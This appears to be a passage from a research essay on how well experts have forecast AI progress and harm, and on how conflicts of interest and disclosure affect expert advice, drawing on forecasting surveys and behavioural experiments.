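It is hard to show that a panel answered a question about values well, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Researchers can at least test whether the answer reflects the members' views or the organisers' choices. They could draw several panels from the same population, have a different team of experts brief each one, and ask each what probability of a given loss would justify a given safeguard. The choice of experts would seem to matter little if every panel chose a figure close to 0.5 per cent. But if one panel chose 0.5 per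 cent and another 5 per cent, whoever picked the experts might in effect be picking the policy. A second set of panels, all given the same briefing, would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

Researchers should also question members again some months later. Members who drop a view soon after the final session may have been influenced more by the mood in the room than by the evidence.

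Showing that panels improve policy would require comparing similar decisions made with and without them. A government that makes many such decisions could randomly choose which ones go to a panel, and record its provisional choice on each before the panel meets. Others could then see what the panel changed and whether the government gave a reason when it rejected the panel's advice. Later they could check whether the government missed fewer foreseeable harms when it used a panel, and whether the people who bore the risk found those decisions easier to accept.

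## How accurate expert forecasts about AI have been

Even if the public decides how much AI risk to accept, someone still has to estimate the risk, usually an expert. Many expert forecasts about AI can now be checked, but far more of these concern AI's capabilities than the harm it causes.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts, on political experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, which made him wonder what "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue.

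### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers might do better than political analysts, since they help to build what they are forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

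The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys could justify a large revision, but researchers who had anticipated those systems would have had less to revise.

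The survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. But only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question came after questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

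Even the question about tasks had two versions. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting both versions equally, because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also make judgement calls when they fit the curves and combine them.

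Wording can matter even more when people estimate very small risks. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers' answers probably vary less, because many have thought about the subject before and are used to numbers.

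Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part in the survey, and Grace and colleagues do not present the results as a reliable guide to the future. They say their respondents are experts in AI but are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

### A tournament between experts and superforecasters

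If subject experts lack forecasting skill and skilled forecasters lack subject knowledge, working together might help both. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

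After months of discussion, the median AI expert's estimate of the extinction risk from AI was still about eight times the median superforecaster's. The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 9 per cent. Few participants changed their views, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. If the groups had disagreed mainly because each knew facts the other did not, the discussion should have brought them closer. They probably started from different assumptions about how readily the world changes, and arguments about AI did little to shift those assumptions.

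By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and that the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
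| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result was about 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters' (8.6 divided by 2.3). Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should therefore have favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1 after that result. Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

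Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on the questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured, the experts by more. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

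Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it did not beat extending the trend either. Both groups still did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

### Experts who misjudged the present

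In a 2025 study by the institute, biosecurity experts predicted that AI models would need years more to match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, when models had already done so. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI's review of a separate survey, cites the same study as evidence that biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much help AI could give.

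These experts were wrong about what current AI models could do, as well as what future ones would do. They knew from years of laboratory work how hard the problems were, but not how well the newest models could solve them. This gap in their knowledge is fairly easy to fix by giving the models the test and showing the experts the results. An AI developer, by contrast, can see the score but may not know how much a high-scoring model would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

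The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of computer scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In an early report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them less than a year later.

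The wording of a question also led to a reporting error in LEAP. The question asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is sure that 20 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 20 per cent, even if they see no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected its report, as noted in a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

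In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecasts therefore implied less than half an hour of further improvement in the remaining seven months.

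The panel has raised its expectations. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.2 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who started lower and ended only slightly below the experts. Events seem to have moved superforecasters more than the arguments in 2022 did, although the panels and questions differed.

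### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panellist, included his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most people's but were still mostly too slow.

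| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
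| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated the importance of small gains in low test scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If a score of 2 per cent doubles every six months, it reaches 32 per cent in two years, but someone who expected it to gain 2 points every six months would have predicted 10 per cent.

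Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 thought AI would take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median date in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who had argued that outsiders could not set reasonable limits on AI, was one of the few people to predict the wave of mathematical results. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

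Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's count.

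Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts by 421 people of what AI would achieve in 2025. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points and overestimated its score on a programming test by 7. Most had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. They were mostly early in their careers, so expecting fast progress seems to have helped them more than seniority would have.

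All these results come from one period of unusually fast progress, which favors forecasters who tend to expect fast progress. If progress had stalled in 2025, perhaps because companies ran short of chips, the superforecasters might have been more accurate than the newsletter readers.

### Why company leaders came close

Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. By this standard, the people with the largest financial stake predicted AI progress better than most of those without one.

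AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. By September 2026, the website had settled five prominent predictions and marked four wrong. These included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Much of the difference comes from the grading. The website marks a prediction wrong if it misses its deadline, while Todd counts one that comes true a few months late as nearly right. The website also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average.

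Company leaders see models before release and know how much computing power they have bought, which should help most with forecasts a year or so ahead. They also control some of the outcomes, so the head of an AI company who predicts that it will launch an agent this year is partly describing the company's plans.

AI company leaders also had an incentive to make the predictions that turned out to be right. They raise money by convincing investors that their technology will improve quickly, so they might have predicted fast progress whether or not they had good evidence for it. A prediction they would have made either way provides no information. An investigator could distinguish knowledge from salesmanship by looking for predictions that went against a leader's interests, such as a delay to the company's own product or a rival taking the lead. A slow period would also help, because a leader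 with real knowledge should predict it.

Even without that test, the record is a reason not to dismiss what company leaders say about capabilities merely because they profit when investors believe their next model will be powerful. A government that dismissed their forecasts as salesmanship in early 2025 would have been less prepared than one that accepted their predicted dates and added a year. But the record gives no reason to trust what they say about danger, because Todd's scorecard contains no forecasts about safeguards, and companies also benefit when regulators believe their safeguards are good enough.

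### From capability to harm

Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon be better at reading scans. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published by the conservative site Townhall, uses Hinton's later admission of error to argue against pessimism about AI. One bad forecast about jobs is little evidence of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it shows how someone can understand a technology well and still misjudge its effects. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to doctors and decide what to do about unclear results, and hospitals take time to change how they work.

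Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by 2026. Someone could have predicted every AI test score and still wrongly expected mass unemployment.

The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review also did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. OpenAI raised its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which they had given only a 30 per cent chance of happening. That rating describes what a model could help someone do rather than the harm done, so even the survey's questions about risk were partly about capability.

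Harm is harder to forecast partly because there is less to extrapolate from. Companies publish new test scores with almost every model, while serious AI-enabled attacks are rarer and victims may hide them. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, whereas predicting that AI will pass a maths test does not make the test harder. If a forecaster says that AI will shut down hospitals and the hospitals fix their computers in response, the forecast will be wrong because they acted on it.

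Errors about capability can still lead to errors about harm. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Treating these as the only two possibilities, an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance should put the overall risk at

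0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent makes the overall risk 6.8 per cent. An expert who has underestimated AI's progress may therefore have underestimated the danger too, even if their opinion of how dangerous a given system would be stays the same. But the calculation depends on the figures of 2 and 10 per cent, which nobody has tested.

The 2022 tournament allowed an early test of whether accurate forecasters see the risks differently. Across its participants, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and a small set of questions measures skill imprecisely, which hides real relationships. If the risk estimates themselves contain no measurement error, the correlation that researchers should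 expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects lasting skill instead of luck. With a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, too small to distinguish from chance among 169 people. And a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate forecasters believe about extinction, which is some way short of showing that they are right.

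### Forecasts of harm that can be scored

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers lack any sound basis. LEAP also includes forecasts of smaller harms that will have clear answers. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters put the chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031, so the absence of such an event by then would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

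Forecasts about cybercrime can be checked sooner, because the FBI reports losses every year. Those losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 per cent a year. Extending past trends beat individual forecasters in the tournament, so extending this one is a good benchmark for the experts' forecasts.

| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Trend since 2022 |
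|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25bn | $31bn | $27bn |
| 2028 | $35bn | $50bn | $43bn |
| 2031 | $46bn | $70bn | $87bn |

For 2031, the simple trend is higher than even the experts' forecast for rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, and a trend based on two years of data is a crude guide. But if losses do reach $87 billion, the experts will have underestimated a harm, as they did the test scores.

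Scoring these forecasts will not show how much of the loss AI caused, because the FBI's total includes frauds that would have happened without AI. Researchers can also score at most one of the two columns of expert forecasts, since AI progress cannot be both slow and rapid. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a similar problem for AI forecasting systems. These systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how much of that skill carries over to conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first.

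LEAP could test whether skill at forecasting capabilities carries over to forecasting harms. It could rank its panellists on their capability forecasts for 2026 and 2027, then compare how well the top and bottom quarters forecast harms recorded in later years. The harms should come from several areas, such as fraud, hospital shutdowns and accidents with automated vehicles, so that one wave of attacks does not decide the result. If the top quarter clearly beat the bottom quarter and an extrapolation of the trend, governments would have a reason to give more weight to those panellists' forecasts of harms that cannot be scored yet. If it did no better, a good record of forecasting AI test scores would not be a reason to trust a panellist's judgement of danger.

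The results should also be reported separately for each kind of harm, because a single average could hide bias in AI experts' forecasts about some of them. A study of about one million forecasts found that forecasting platforms were accurate overall but biased in some of the most consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

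Even a carefully worded forecasting question can exclude the kind of event it was meant to cover. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

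## Whether financial interests change expert judgement

Company leaders have forecast AI progress fairly well, but they had a financial reason to make the same forecasts even without evidence, so their record cannot show how much money affected their judgement. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by assigning people an interest at random. If chance decides which side each person works for, the two groups should start with similar knowledge and opinions, so a large difference between their later judgements probably comes from the side they worked for.

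### How an honest person's judgement bends

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues randomly assigned the two people in each pair to be plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a crash. Both received the same file of testimony and witness reports. Each then predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, and earned a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560, and plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants', according to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997).

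The researchers call this a self-serving bias. The participants had a reason to guess honestly, so they probably believed what they wrote. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some people learned their role before they read the file and others afterwards. Those who learned it first disagreed more about the award and settled less often, which suggests that the bias enters while people interpret the evidence. A scientist who joins an AI company and then reads its safety tests is in a similar position.

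The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Participants who knew their roles were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. One statistical analysis favoured a model with no effect, although Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful.

Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Having people write down the weaknesses in their own case helped more, as Babcock and colleagues found with 49 pairs of business students. Without the exercise, the two sides' predictions differed by about $21,800 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. With it, the figures were about $4,700 and 4 per cent. An AI company could ask its safety staff to list the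 weaknesses in their own case before they recommend releasing a model. The exercise may help them less, though, because several years in a job attach people to a side much more strongly than half an hour in a classroom role.

Even a brief role with no money at stake can affect predictions. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. More than half of those arguing for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those arguing against it. Most had learned their role less than an hour earlier. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

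Spamann could detect bias without knowing which side would have won, because if two randomly formed groups make systematically different predictions, at least one must be biased. The same method could reveal bias in estimates of AI risk that nobody can yet check, though it would not show whose estimates were wrong.

### Professionals and their clients

Working professionals may be more careful than students. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent. The auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm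 that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Another of their experiments set money against loyalty to a client. People acting as agents for the buyer or seller of a company advised their clients, then gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned a bonus if it was close to the valuation by a panel of finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, but the effects they reported added up to only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

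Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if the price favoured their client, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. This suggests that an adviser who sells their shares in an AI company could still favour the company out of loyalty. It does not show that money is harmless, because there were only 56 agents and a $2 million change in the price altered an agent's pay by just $1, whereas an AI researcher's shares may be worth more than a house.

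### The jar of coins

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that people can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether they do. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Before guessing, they also received written advice from someone who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

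A guesser earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors and nothing for missing by more than $5. Some advisers were paid the same way, so they did best by giving good advice. The others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 when it was more than $5 too high. Some guessers paired with these advisers saw a note in large bold type under the advice about how the adviser was paid.

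The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table gives the averages from Cain's dissertation, which reports the experiment in detail.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
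| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers exaggerated by an extra $4. Guessers became more suspicious and went about $6.00 below the advice instead of about $3.35, but this extra adjustment of about $2.65 was too small to make up for the added exaggeration.

The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but this does not show that disclosure helped, because high and low guesses cancel out in an average. If two people guess $10 and $26 for an $18 jar, their average is exactly right even though each is wrong by $8. With disclosure, individual errors grew by about 30 per cent and guessers earned about a fifth less. The increase in errors is statistically significant, while the fall in pay narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

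The hidden conflict did almost no harm, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice corrected this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which people could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. This time the guessers' extra caution was statistically significant and tended to make their estimates more accurate, but they still earned less with disclosure than without it.

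Most of the distortion in the coin experiment was deliberate, unlike in the lawsuit. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict gave advice that was on average $7.10 above their own estimates, compared with $3.32 for those whose conflict stayed hidden. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for the larger gap. Advisers who disclose may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel less guilty once the listener has been warned. In one of the follow-up studies, people considered misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

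### When disclosure helps

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if the person picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended it, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81 per cent if the adviser had disclosed it. People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would be like calling the adviser corrupt.

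People were much less likely to follow the bad advice when somebody else secretly told them about the conflict. Choosing in private and having time to think also helped. A minister should therefore read about an adviser's shares before the meeting, instead of hearing about them from the adviser, and should decide after the adviser has left.

A second opinion can also help, but in the experiments it did so only when people received both opinions at once and knew which adviser had a conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Punishing biased advisers or providing many rounds of feedback might help too, but Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that either is practical when bias is hard to identify. Bias is especially hard to identify in estimates of catastrophic risk.

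*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A company scientist who sincerely interprets ambiguous test results optimistically gives no such sign of dishonesty.

Laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors have had mixed results. Research reviewed in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, small payments fell and larger ones rose. Deck and Tracy suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. That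 competition is absent when a government wants advice on a new AI model and can get it only from the company that built it.

Disclosure is still worth having, because people are entitled to know who pays their advisers and because nobody can study hidden financial ties. But if a government can find an equally good adviser without a conflict of interest, it should use that adviser.

### What happens when industry pays for research

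*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that in medicine, studies funded by the makers of a drug or device routinely find greater effectiveness than other studies do. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Systematic reviews by researchers with funding from the soft drinks industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity.

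These comparisons concern what researchers concluded, so they are stronger evidence of influence than a list of who took money. But nobody assigned the funding at random. A drug company may pay for large trials only of drugs it already expects to work, and some of the difference in results would then come from the drugs rather than from bias. This explanation works less well for the reviews of sugar and obesity, because the reviewers could all read much the same published research.

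Funding can also distort a whole field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers use methods that tend to find harm from a product and 50 use methods that tend to find none, and each publishes one paper a year. Half the papers report harm. If a company funds only the second group, and the money lets them publish twice as much, the share falls to a third (50 papers out of 150). This can happen even if every researcher is honest and works without interference. Philosophers of science call this "industrial selection", and rules against corrupting individual scientists would not prevent it.

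A company can also choose which of its own results to publish, or design a study in ways that favour one answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from research on Facebook. One internal study by Meta, its owner, counted a benefit to users' well-being as statistically significant if the probability of a result at least as strong arising by chance was below 10 per cent. A later collaboration found that leaving the platform before the 2020 US election reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. The corresponding probability was 1.5 per cent, but it rose to 7.6 per cent after a correction for testing many outcomes. The researchers therefore did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the 10 per cent threshold that the internal study used for benefits.

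The correction was good scientific practice, and the researchers may not have been trying to protect Meta. The problem is the difference in standards, which could also arise in AI safety if a company accepted weak evidence that its safeguards worked but demanded strong evidence that they had failed.

### Ties in technology research

The large study closest to AI is about social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken money from them, or collaborated with their staff recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. They found such ties in 49 per cent of the articles, but a tie was apparent from the article itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 articles that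 declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties.

Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had a tie to industry, but one such author is enough to connect an article to industry. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of funding and collaboration. Authors who published often in these journals were especially likely to have ties, and so were the academics who edited the articles. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had one with recent industry ties, and none of those articles disclosed the ties.

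The true figures are probably higher, because companies and researchers do not announce every grant. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They estimate that about 80 per cent of the articles had some connection to industry, after allowing for anonymous reviewers. That estimate is much less certain than the 49 per cent figure, because it relies on the few reviewers who let the journals name them.

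A tie in this study can also be weak. A biologist who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee would count as having a tie when writing about Facebook. This definition is reasonable for disclosure rules, but it groups very different relationships together.

The study found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies might prefer the first subject because it draws attention to users' choices instead of product design. But the study could not establish whether money had changed what researchers studied, or whether companies had funded researchers who already studied subjects the companies liked. It also did not test whether researchers with industry ties reached different conclusions from those without them.

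Other work suggests that industry influence is extensive in computer science too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), which compares the technology industry with big tobacco, and a 2025 study by Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg of conflicts of interest in research on language processing. A count of ties in AI research would show how hard it might be to assemble an independent panel. Showing that the ties change experts' judgement would require comparing the conclusions that experts with and without ties draw from the same evidence.

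### Knowledge and other loyalties

Defenders of industry experts reply that the people with the relevant knowledge often have a financial interest too. Social media companies control most of the data on their platforms, and only they can run experiments on all their users. Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as those without, possibly because they reported findings that nobody else could have made. In AI, a rule against all industry ties could exclude the people who have worked with the newest models.

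Whether a biased expert is worth consulting depends partly on how many others are available. Suppose, with invented figures, that insiders' estimates lean 10 points in the industry's favour and otherwise miss by about 10 points, while outsiders' estimates have no lean but miss by about 20. By the formula for shared bias, a single insider has a typical error of about 14 points and a single outsider 20, so a minister who can ask only one person would do better to ask the insider. If their other errors are independent, the average of three insiders' estimates is as accurate as the average of three outsiders'. Larger groups of outsiders are more accurate than insider groups of the same size, because averaging does not remove the insiders' shared lean. A company scientist could therefore be useful as a sole adviser, even though a panel of twenty company scientists could be less accurate than a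 panel of twenty outsiders.

Loyalties can also bias people who own no shares. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football match between their universities. Each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI, or calling such warnings hype, has a reputation to protect. A researcher whose salary comes from a donor worried about AI catastrophe may also find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. The experiments on students and auditors give no reason to think these researchers are immune to bias.

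This is a good argument against treating company money as the only source of bias, but not a reason to ignore that money. Biases in different directions partly cancel, whereas panel members who all come from AI companies may share a commercial reason to believe that their safeguards work. Adding a researcher with safety-focused funding could improve the panel's average judgement even if that researcher were equally biased the other way. It would not correct a bias that both groups shared, such as overestimating how powerful AI will become, which could help companies attract investors and safety researchers attract donors.

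### An experiment with AI experts

To measure the effect among AI experts, researchers could give several hundred of them the same test results and description of safeguards for an unreleased model. They would randomly assign each expert to advise the developer, a government, a group campaigning for stricter rules, or nobody. Every expert would then privately predict how many of 100 attacks by an outside team would get past the safeguards, and earn a bonus for accuracy.

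The outside team would then carry out the attacks to measure each group's error. If the developer's advisers predicted 5 successes on average, the campaigners' advisers predicted 15 and the true number was 12, both groups would have erred in their clients' favour, the developer's advisers by 7 and the campaigners' by 3. Comparing these errors with those of the experts who advised nobody would show how much of each came from the adviser's role and how much from a mistake that everyone made.

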